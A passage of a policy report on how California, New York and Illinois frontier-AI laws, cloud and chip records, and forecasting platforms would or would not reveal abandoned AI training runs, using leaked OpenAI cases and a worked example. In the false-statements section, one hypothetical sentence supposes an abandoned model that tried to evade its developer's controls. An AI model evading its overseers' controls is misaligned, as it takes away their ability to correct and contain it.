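### Whistleblowers and false statements

California and Illinois protect employees who report problems if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. In Illinois, they can also report to the state's emergency management agency. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least every quarter.

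These whistleblower provisions would do little for an engineer who saw the example run stall, because the engineer probably works on training and has no responsibility for safety incidents. Even a safety employee would need to report a danger or a violation. A weak model is not dangerous, and keeping quiet about it violates none of these laws. If a state required developers to report abandoned runs, hiding one would become a violation that employees could report, without any change to the state's whistleblower rules. The New York act has no whistleblower section of its own.

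The bans on false statements are similarly narrow. A frontier developer must not materially deceive people about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large frontier developer must also not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

An executive could break this rule by claiming that none of the company's models had ever tried to evade its controls, while knowing that an abandoned model above the threshold had done so. Claiming that every large run had met expectations would not break it, because that claim concerns performance. The rule also does not apply to a company that makes no statement.

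### The example run in three states

Suppose the run starts on 1 March 2028, when every duty under the three laws is in force. The developer has more than $500 million in revenue, operates in all three states and has already released another large model, so it has registered and published its framework.

In the first version of events, training starts on 1 March, the developer abandons it on day 50, and nobody uses the model. The developer does not have to file anything when it starts or abandons the run. It owes no transparency report because it never deploys the model, and the model has caused no incident. The next quarterly summary does not have to mention an unused model. Only the Illinois auditor might find out about the run, and the published report could omit it.

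In the second version, the developer stops training on day 50 but lets its programmers use the model as a coding assistant until 30 June, then drops it. At 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP the model never passed the threshold, and the developer no longer intends to finish it, so it probably isn't a frontier model and the summary probably doesn't have to cover this use. If the chips had averaged 50% utilisation, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the summary would have to cover it.

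| What happened to the model | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody used it | No filing | No filing | No filing, though the auditor may see the records |
| Employees used it, total of 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably no filing | Probably no filing | Probably no filing, though the auditor may see the records |
| Employees used it, total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Summary of any risk assessment | Summary of any risk assessment | Summary of any risk assessment, and the auditor checks that the company sent it |

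In the last case, officials in three states might learn that the company had an unreleased model, but probably not that it was half-trained or that its results were disappointing. If the summary arrived during the spring, it would describe a model in use, and the company would not have to correct it after 30 June. In all of these cases, the public would learn nothing unless the Illinois auditor's published report mentioned the run.

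National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to write a memorandum setting out how they classified each model, the compute they assumed, their revenue and their connections to New York. A memorandum on the example run would include the planned 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would keep it in its own files and send it to the state only if officials asked for it.

### Why California moved from training to release

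SB 1047, which the California legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed its main duties earlier, requiring developers to put safety measures in place before they began to train a covered model. A previous draft, in LegiPlex's record, also applied to companies that operate computing clusters. When a customer wanted enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to follow written procedures, including assessing what the customer intended to do with it.

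SB 1047 would not have revealed how a run ended, because safety measures adopted before training look the same whether the run succeeds or fails. But it would have tied the developer's preparations to a specific time, so an investigator could have asked what became of the model. Its rule for cluster operators would have been more useful, since a second company would have had some record of a customer preparing for a large run. SB 53 has no equivalent of either requirement.

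In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly, Newsom refused to settle for a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, whose final report came out in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the report's strong emphasis on transparency and reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, wrote that emphasis into SB 53 the following month. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same change in New York and Michigan, where legislators had moved away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

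Legislators probably tied the main report to release because they were writing existing practice into law. Companies usually publish a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, when they release the model, and SB 53 accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Companies had no comparable custom of announcing runs before they knew the results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that modest laws that mirror industry practice have passed while more demanding ones have failed. A duty to disclose failed runs would not have matched any industry practice, and companies would have had many commercial reasons to oppose it.

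By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's legal definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A higher threshold would exempt runs like the example, while a definition that outsiders could check might make hidden runs easier to find.

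### What the states had done by December 2026

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November and that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register before 1 January 2027. The state's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the risk summaries, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. It is less clear how the state will treat a company that does not register. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a spokesperson declined to give details.

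The state also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a further requirement for emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down a model that is out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Neither the centre nor the proposal concerns the outcome of training runs.

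Companies have been filing in California for almost a year, but their incident reports and risk summaries are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services has not yet produced its first annual report. That report covers incidents but not the summaries, so it would not show how many unreleased models companies had reported to the state.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer and published on 10 November 2026, is the most detailed public examination of SB 53. Its title describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The study identifies early decisions that will shape the law's results, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. It also recommends stronger evaluation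 and better reporting of serious incidents.

The study's account of the law seems right, and it explains why the approach reveals so little about failed runs. Officials can check a company's claim that a model is safe, but a company that abandons a run makes no claim about it. One of the study's authors has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, which adds to their expertise but is also relevant when judging their recommendations.

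### Federal attempts to override the state laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard". Mondaq quotes the order's complaint about "50 discordant" state standards. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as an immediate target in Washington.

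An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law can override one if Congress says so or a court finds a conflict, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. After the order, New York finished amending its act in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July despite the administration's strong opposition, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

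The three laws may influence companies everywhere in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in these states and across the country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. That argument is strongest for frameworks and transparency reports, which a company publishes once for all its customers, and weaker for confidential filings, since a company has no reason to send a risk summary to a state that doesn't require one.

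Each law also allows federal rules to replace some or all of its requirements. California and New York can let developers satisfy the incident-reporting rules by meeting a federal standard that is at least as strict, although New York would still require copies of the reports. In Illinois a federal substitute could satisfy the whole Act, but only if it included comparably strong independent audits. The federal incident reporting that Clayton's task force is considering might qualify in California and New York. Developers there would still have to publish frameworks and send their quarterly summaries, unless Congress overrode those duties.

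## Finding out about a run that nobody reported

The public has learned about failed training runs mostly from journalists citing anonymous sources close to the companies. No known case first became public through a government filing. The two best-documented cases concern OpenAI.

### Two runs that became known through leaks

In late 2022 OpenAI began work on a model code-named Arrakis, which it hoped would match GPT-4 and cost less to run. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* gives the fullest account. The model was partly sparse, meaning that only some of the network processes each input. The design did well in early tests, but soon after training began in spring 2023 the team saw that the larger model was not performing well enough. The engineers spent a month trying to fix it before OpenAI's leaders cancelled it.

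The Information reported the news about four months later, on 17 October 2023, in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*, which cited people with knowledge of the situation. The United States had no reporting requirement yet. President Biden signed his executive order 13 days later, and Arrakis was neither under way nor planned when the Commerce Department sent out its survey in January. The order's threshold would probably have excluded the run anyway, since the first publicly known model above 10^26 FLOP did not appear until 2025.

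The leak left out a good deal. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project*, reports that some executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, were disappointed. But neither Meyer nor The Decoder gives the number of chips or the compute, so a forecaster could not have told how large the failed run was. The cause is also unclear, since The Information blames poor efficiency while The Decoder mentions problems with quality. The Decoder adds that OpenAI might use its work on Arrakis in another model, called Gobi. The run would still count as abandoned if OpenAI reused only the ideas, but not if it reused the weights.

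The second case, Orion, was OpenAI's attempt at GPT-5. On 20 December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for it, each lasting months. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the Journal's sources said new problems appeared each time and the results fell short of researchers' hopes. TechSpot adds that the first run was slower than expected, suggesting that a full-scale run would take an extremely long time.

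Other leaks had already described the result. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary from the training company DeepLearning.AI, relays reports that Orion had finished training and improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It also relays unnamed Google employees' complaints that the next version of Gemini was disappointing despite more data and computing power.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, so the run missed its target but was not abandoned. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o and had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that it would be the last model the company built by the old method of pre-training alone. That hints at disappointment, but the company had never published a target for the model.

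The Journal put the first run around mid-2023 and reported that OpenAI was ready to start the second by May 2024 and expected it to last through November. The article appeared about 18 months after the first run and weeks after the second was due to end. The US had no reporting duty at the time of the first run. Biden's order was in force throughout 2024, so if OpenAI received the Commerce Department's survey that January, it may have mentioned the project in its answer. The quarterly notices were still a proposal. The Defense Production Act keeps survey answers confidential, so the public would have depended on the leaks anyway.

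The two stories may overlap. OODA Loop's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* says that Orion had been in development for more than 18 months by December 2024, which dates its start to the first half of 2023, when OpenAI was training Arrakis. If the run that the Journal placed around mid-2023 was Arrakis, a count of failures based on press reports would include the same run twice. Both leaks came from OpenAI, one of the most closely watched companies in the industry. Developers that attract fewer reporters may have had as many failures without anyone hearing of them.

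### Evidence outside the company

A regulator that suspects a missing report can look for evidence without waiting for a leak. A large run needs chips, buildings and electricity, and the companies that supply them keep records. The table lists the main sources that an official or an outsider could compare with a filing.

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves open | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|---|
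| Cloud providers' records | The customer, the chip-hours and probably the type of work | Which model the customer trained, and how good it was | The providers, who need them for billing |
| Reports on large clusters | The owner, the location and the maximum speed | Whether anyone trained a model there | Perhaps the Commerce Department, for early 2024 |
| Chip sales and customs data | Who bought chips, and roughly how many | What the buyer did with them | Chip makers, sellers and customs offices |
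| Power use and infrared images | That a site is working hard | Whether the work is AI training | Utilities, site owners and satellite operators |
| Independent compute estimates | The rough size of announced runs | Runs that nobody announced | The public |
| Auditors | Whatever the company's logs contain | Companies that have no auditor | The auditor and its client |
| Employees | Which model failed, and often why | Usually the exact compute | Whoever they choose to tell |

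Most of these sources show only that chips were in use. To learn what the chips produced, an official needs someone who has seen the company's logs or worked on the model.

### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for using cloud providers as a check. Many developers rent their chips, and the provider already records which chips each customer used and for how long. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could use such records to work out whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work took. The two look different from outside because a cluster that serves users exchanges constant traffic with the internet, while a cluster in training mostly reads data stored on site.

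Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained on signals such as power draw, network traffic and how hard the chips are working has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software still works when a customer tries to disguise a training run as something else.

If the developer in the example had rented its 50,000 chips and filed nothing, the provider's records would still show 60 million chip-hours after 50 days. At the chips' peak speed, that is 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the American threshold. At the 35% utilisation the developer actually achieved, it is 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. An official who saw only the chip-hours would therefore know that the run might have crossed the threshold, but would need the provider's utilisation data to find out that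 it hadn't.

The end of the run would be harder to spot. If the developer reserved the chips for 120 days and returned them on day 50, the cloud provider would notice. But a company that abandons one model usually has other work waiting, and if it moved the chips to that work the next morning, the bill wouldn't change. More detailed records might show a stop and a restart, but a hardware fault would look much the same.

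Heim and colleagues accept that providers can't confirm finer details, such as what data a customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. How well a model performed is surely another such detail. Providers may eventually offer "confidential computing", in which a protected part of the chip certifies facts about a job without revealing the rest. Nvidia's H100 has such a feature, but Ansari notes that current versions do not support jobs spread over several chips, and a large training run needs thousands.

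Companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, are a bigger problem because they supply their own computing. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to them, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by calling its usage internal, but the developer would then be keeping its own record. Companies that rent out computing aren't always independent of their customers either. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Anthropic has partnerships with both Amazon and Google, so a provider may lose money if people learn that its customer's model has failed.

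A customer can also split a run among providers. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Each provider would see only its own part, so they would have to share information to notice the full run.

### The American proposal to check cloud customers

The US government has tried to make cloud providers collect and report some of this information. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau compared these checks to the "Know Your Customer" rules in other industries, and they would also extend to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

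The proposal would also have required a provider to tell the department when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. According to *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a note by the law firm Gibson Dunn, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability of such a transaction, and officials could infer that awareness if the provider had deliberately avoided finding out.

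If the developer in the example had been a foreign company renting American chips, this rule might have put its run on record without the developer filing anything. The provider's duty to report would have applied early, because it covered transactions that could lead to training. But the duty did not depend on how the training ended, so the provider would have had no reason to report again on day 50. The rule would not have covered an American developer. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers who use computing on the scale of the most advanced models.

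The proposal imposed no immediate obligations, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, and the department took comments until 29 April 2024. It relied on two executive orders, one from the last days of President Trump's first term and one that President Biden issued in 2023, since revoked. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, based on a March 2025 copy of the text, still classed it as a proposal. It probably never took effect, since the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) was still calling in June 2026 for cloud providers to be required to check their customers.

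American export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that the rules do not generally stop a data centre outside China from renting them to a Chinese customer over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate such rentals. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. At the end of July the Senate had not yet voted on it, and Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defense bill.

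Even if it passed, the bill would do little to reveal failed runs, because it concerns who may use the chips. It also leaves the bureau to write the restrictions. A provider that had to show it was not serving a banned customer would need better records of who its customers were. Those records would help an investigator but would probably not cover what an American company did with rented chips. There is also disagreement about which services the bill should cover. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a research institute, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

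### Clusters, chips and electricity

Reports on computing clusters would show what a company could have trained. The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024 would have covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with connections between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second (Ward, Townsend and Lo, 2024, *Commerce Department Proposes Reporting Requirements for Certain Artificial Intelligence Models*). A cluster with exactly that capacity would take about 33 days to perform 10^26 operations at 35% utilisation. If its owner reported no training run for a year, an official could reasonably ask what the cluster had been used for.

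The answer might be innocent, since companies also use such clusters to serve customers and run experiments. The limit would also have missed some clusters capable of training a reportable model, including the one in the example.

Ward and colleagues, lawyers at Dorsey & Whitney, thought companies might add terms to their contracts to get the information they needed for their reports. The owner of a cluster and the developer using it would then each have had an account of the same work, which would have helped a regulator notice when one of them had not reported.

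Advanced chips are easier to track than most goods because very few factories make them. Ansari considers a registry that tracks each chip from factory to disposal achievable in the near term, and customs data can already help trace shipments. Software could also check where a chip is by timing how long it takes to answer a signal from a known server, since no signal travels faster than light. One estimate puts the cost of such a system below $1 million over several years. With a registry, an official could see that a company owned 50,000 chips and kept them at a particular site, but not whether it used them for one large run or a thousand small ones.

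American chip export rules have also been too unstable to provide a steady record. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its "AI Diffusion Rule" in January 2025 and later informally rescinded it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

Electricity use gives a rough idea of when a site is active. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 1.26 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. At that rate, the example run would use about 76 gigawatt-hours in 50 days, an average of 63 megawatts. By comparison, BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. An electricity company would notice the example run, and infrared images could reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre.

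Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm. A sudden fall in consumption on day 50 would be a useful clue, but it would happen only if the developer left the chips idle.

### Estimates, auditors and employees

Independent researchers can check some of the figures that developers report. If a company claimed 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that outside researchers estimate used 10^26, officials would have good reason to ask for its logs. Smaller discrepancies are weak evidence of misreporting, because many outside estimates are rough ones based on a model's test scores.

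There are no test scores from which to estimate the computing power used in an abandoned run. A researcher would need to know how many chips were used and for how long, and the published accounts of Arrakis give neither. Such estimates are therefore much better for catching a developer that understates the size of a released model than one that never mentions a run.

Inspectors can go further because they can visit the data centre. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now, though it takes a lot of work and inspectors are there only part of the time. He cites a scheme that sorts AI audits into four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors make short-notice visits, test samples of the hardware and watch continuously for deliberate deception. The researchers who proposed the scheme say such audits are not yet feasible.

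An ordinary auditor doesn't need to go that far to find a failed run, since the company's training logs would show when the run began, how its results changed and when it stopped. But the auditor needs a reason to look at those logs and permission to write about them. The Illinois audits, which concern safety rules, may provide neither.

Employees are the only source in the table that has revealed failed runs. They know which model disappointed and why, and a reporter needs no legal power to ask them. They take a risk by talking, because the state whistleblower laws would rarely protect them. But someone who left a project early may not know whether colleagues later rescued it, and an employee who opposed a design may be quick to call it a failure.

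### Whether anyone can verify a filing

Ansari examined the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary testing of models, and found that all three depended on figures that companies report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check whether a company had stated its compute correctly, disclosed the runs it should have, or evaded a threshold, for example by spreading a run across several providers. The review doesn't cover the state laws, but they also rely on companies' own figures.

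Heim and colleagues are more optimistic, although they wrote two years earlier and were not answering Ansari. They think providers could use the data they already have to check whether customers are obeying reporting rules, and they criticise the American and European approaches for lacking practical tools such as random spot checks. Ansari agrees that providers' records and physical inspections are usable today, but he objects that no government has built them into its rules and that nobody knows how well they would work against a developer determined to cheat.

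He also says Biden's order showed that reporting by cloud providers was workable. That seems too generous, because the department proposed its rule for cloud providers but never finalized it, so no provider had to follow it in practice.

How strong the checks need to be depends on who might cheat. Ansari distinguishes ordinary companies from well-funded criminal groups and from governments. A government might open up chips in a laboratory to defeat a built-in meter, but a company is more likely to alter software or disguise its work. To deter a company, the checks only have to make hiding a run more expensive than reporting it. A developer using 50,000 chips would have to conceal its dealings with suppliers, its power bills and the work of hundreds of employees, which would be far more trouble than sending a short notice. If the law gave officials access to the records, they could probably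 find most runs of that size.

Training methods that need less communication between chips could weaken this argument. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on several continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One such model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates between sites only once every 38 minutes, which makes the network traffic much harder to recognise. Nobody knows whether these methods can scale to the largest runs. The example model, with a trillion parameters, would be a hundred times larger than the biggest start-up model.

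These checks would all help to establish that a run took place and how much compute it used, but not how it turned out. Researchers have proposed a technical record that might show the outcome. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and notes which data came next. An inspector can then repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether it produces the next saved copy. In a version that the researcher Yonadav Shavit designed for regulators, the chips would also compute a short digital fingerprint of each copy and store it or send it to a server the inspector trusts, so that the developer could not swap the copies later.

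In the example run, the fingerprints would stop on day 50. An inspector could ask the developer for the last copy, check it against its fingerprint and test how well the model performed. It might do poorly only because it was half-trained, so the inspector would also need to know how well the developer had expected it to do by then.

Shavit leaves secure and efficient versions of these protocols to future work. Chips that reliably count their own operations are also not yet available. An H100 already has counters for this, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough to be useful.

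## Settling a forecasting question that depends on failed runs

Many people forecast AI progress on public platforms, which collect probabilities about future events and score them afterwards. A question about a failed training run is hard to settle on such a platform, because the developer may be the only one who ever learns the outcome.

### How a platform decides an answer

Every question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has written criteria that staff use to resolve it. If the evidence allows, they resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes or No. They resolve it as Ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened, for instance because the available reports don't cover it. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question rested on a false assumption. Ambiguous and annulled questions do not affect anyone's score.

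A question such as "Will a run above 10^27 FLOP fail to beat its predecessor by 2028?" contains several vague terms. "By 2028" could mean by the start or the end of that year, and it is unclear which model is the predecessor or what would count as beating it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which asks whether someone who can see the future could give a definite answer. With tighter definitions, this question would pass.

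Staff still could not settle it from announcements. They could resolve it as Yes only if a developer admitted the failure or someone leaked it. To resolve it as No, they would have to know that no developer anywhere had had such a failure, which no outsider can establish. Metaculus warns against questions with no clear way to resolve as No, because realistically they can only resolve as Yes or be annulled. Nobody loses points on an annulled question, so forecasters do best by answering close to 100%, whatever they believe.

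The question's writer could add that it resolves to No if nobody reports a failure. Staff could then close the question, but a run that failed in secret would be recorded as one that never failed.

### Ten runs and four announcements

Suppose ten developers each make one run above 10^27 FLOP. Four of the runs produce strong models, which their developers announce. The other six fail, and nobody mentions them. An outsider would calculate a success rate of 100%, when the true rate is 40%.

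Scoring can make the error worse. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a platform had a question about each of the ten runs. A forecaster who trusted the announcements gave every run a 95% chance of success, and a better-informed one gave every run 40%. Over all ten runs, the trusting forecaster would average 0.54 and the informed one 0.24. If the platform annulled the six questions about failed runs for lack of evidence, the trusting forecaster would average 0.0025 and the informed one 0.36, so the less accurate forecaster would get the better score.

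If a regulator published only the number of runs started, forecasters would know that four of ten had led to an announced model. That would correct the worst of the bias, but the true success rate could still be anywhere from 40% to 100%, assuming the four announced models were real successes. Developers may have finished some of the other six models and kept them in-house, or may still be training them.

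The same two numbers would also fit a history in which one of the four announced models missed its target and two of the six unannounced runs supplied weights for later models. That history would have five failures instead of six, counting the missed target and the four abandoned runs. A forecaster who knew only the number of starts could not tell the two histories apart.

Published lists of models don't help either. A model qualifies for the dataset behind *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast of model releases, if it has more than 1,000 citations or cost more than $1 million to train. A failed run can easily cost that much, but researchers can add it only if they know it happened.

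### Questions that platforms have asked

The closest real question to the invented one is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which has a threshold of 10^27 FLOP and closes on 1 June 2027. Although the title refers to training, a model counts only if it is published on or before 31 May 2027, so an abandoned run can never produce a Yes.

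The criteria are otherwise careful. The organisers will accept developers' statements first and Epoch AI's estimates second, including those Epoch AI labels speculative. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, they will consult experts and other research groups. They will void the question if a model published before the question opened in September 2025 turns out to have reached 10^27 FLOP.

Another question probably depended on the reports that Biden's 2023 executive order required. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a deadline of the start of 2026. The community forecast was 90% in mid-January 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January, and Metaculus annulled the question, presumably because the government no longer had a process for making such a finding. Weeks later xAI released Grok-3, which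 Epoch AI estimates was well above the threshold, so the forecasters' only mistake may have been expecting the government to make the finding.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) had given an 89% chance that the order would end or change materially before November 2028, and that question resolved Yes on the day Trump revoked the order. Had the other question included a sentence about what would happen if the order lapsed, its outcome would have been predictable. Even if the order had survived, officials could have known of a model above 10^26 without any forecaster hearing of it, because the filings were confidential.

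On Manifold, people bet play money, and the person who creates a market usually decides the result. Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt* is a rare example of a market about a failed run. Its creator opened it after OpenAI said it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The market resolves Yes if a reputable news source, such as The Information, indicates that OpenAI had already begun a GPT-5 run and abandoned it to start the newly announced one. Traders at one point put the chance at 34%.

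The creator bet on whether people "find out", so settling the question doesn't require proof that no run failed. But a trader on Manifold disputed the background claim that people "commonly believed" GPT-5 training had begun in 2023, and asked for reputable evidence. The creator cited prices in other Manifold markets, which is weak support because those prices only reflected other traders' guesses.

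The Wall Street Journal's report on Orion looks close to a Yes, since the first run came before OpenAI's announcement. But someone betting on No could argue that this run was a trial whose slow progress changed OpenAI's plans, and that the company never abandoned the project.

Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* resolves to No unless credible reporting before 2027 places such a run in China and includes a valid calculation of its compute. Traders recently put the chance of a Yes at 73%, which combines the chance that the run happens with the chance that somebody documents it. One trader who bet on No cited the risk that a run would go undocumented, and added that Chinese companies increasingly train models in Singapore and Malaysia, where a run would not count.

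Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which copies a Metaculus question, uses a similar rule. It would have resolved No if a company had paused its runs without saying so. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026* avoids the problem because its creator rejects questions that nobody can resolve accurately, and its compute prediction is about a "public model".

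Numerical questions have the same limit. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* covers several years, and staff resolved one of those years at $178 million. They would have given the same answer if a developer had secretly spent $300 million on a run that year.

### What a question writer should specify

A writer can avoid most of these problems by making six decisions before the question opens:

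1. **Source.** Metaculus prefers numbers that a reliable public body publishes regularly. No such series exists for failed runs, so the writer should list the news organisations that count and say whose compute estimates to use. A fallback is important too, because Metaculus staff otherwise replace a source that disappears with the nearest equivalent they can find.
2. **Dates.** The writer needs one period for the run and a later deadline for evidence about it. The news of Arrakis and Orion took months to come out, so a question that closes on the last day of the year it covers will miss many failures.
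3. **Silence.** The criteria should state the result if no evidence appears by the deadline. Otherwise forecasters have to guess what the person resolving the question will do.
4. **No or annulment.** If the question is whether something will become public, silence is a true No. If it is whether a run failed, silence shows nothing, and annulment is more honest. The writer should then expect forecasts to drift upwards, since only a Yes can count.
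5. **Leaks.** The writer should say whether one article with anonymous sources is enough and whether a company's denial cancels it. A stricter writer can accept only companies' own statements, as the creator of a Manifold market on AI agents that run training did.
6. **Confidential filings.** These should count only if a government publishes or officially confirms them.

Annulling a question is less controversial when forecasters know in advance that it could happen. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A* lists arguments against cancelling markets, but makes an exception when the criteria announce the possibility beforehand. It also suggests settling a partly true outcome at a probability, such as 75% Yes. That suits an event that partly happened, but not one that nobody can observe, because the person choosing the percentage would be guessing.

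A named judge can decide the cases that the rules miss. The drawback, as *Types of specification problems in forecasting* notes, is that forecasters must then predict the judge as well as the event. Even a careful writer will leave some doubt. Prieto (2023) reports that of 111 AI questions that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned on Metaculus in 2019, staff had resolved 69 unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 were not yet due, so that figure overstates the number of badly written questions.

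### A weak clause and a strong one

A weak version of the criteria might read:

> This question resolves Yes if a training run above 10^27 FLOP fails to beat its predecessor by 2028. Otherwise it resolves No.

A stronger version is longer and covers less:

> This question resolves Yes if a developer starts a training run in 2027 that is planned to use more than 10^27 FLOP and stops it early without releasing the model or reusing its weights, and if a qualifying report of this appears by 31 December 2028 (UTC). Qualifying reports are public statements by the developer or a government body, and articles in Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal or The Information. Anonymous sources count unless the outlet retracts the article by the deadline. If the report omits the planned compute, an Epoch AI estimate published by the deadline is enough. Reuse of the weights disqualifies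 a run only if a qualifying report mentions it. Confidential filings count only if a government body publishes or confirms them. If qualifying reports contradict each other about whether the run stopped, the question resolves Ambiguous. If no qualifying report appears, it resolves No, which means only that none of these sources reported such a run.

The stronger version leaves out missed targets, since the targets are usually private.

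A hypothetical developer starts a run on 1 March 2027 with 500,000 chips, ten times as many as in the report's example run. It plans to use 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP but abandons the run on day 50, after using 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and reuses nothing from it. It has told a regulator about the run in a confidential notice. The table shows how each clause would work, depending on what becomes public.

| What becomes public | Weak clause | Strong clause |
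|---|---|---|
| A listed newspaper reports the plan and the cancellation in August 2027 | Disputed, because the run never reached 10^27 FLOP and left no finished model to compare | Yes |
| The same article appears in June 2028 | Disputed, and perhaps too late | Yes |
| An anonymous blog describes the run, and no listed outlet follows | Disputed | No |
| The regulator confirms that a developer abandoned a run of this size begun in 2027 | Disputed, for the same reasons as the newspaper article | Yes |
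| Nothing | No, although a run failed | No, meaning no report |

The strong clause makes forecasts harder to interpret. A forecaster who thinks there is an 80% chance that such a run fails, and a 50% chance that a failure becomes public, should answer 40%. Anyone who reads that 40% as the chance of a failure will underestimate it by half. To recover the 80%, they would have to divide by the chance that a failure becomes public, and the few known leaks give almost no basis for estimating that chance.

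### What published totals would add

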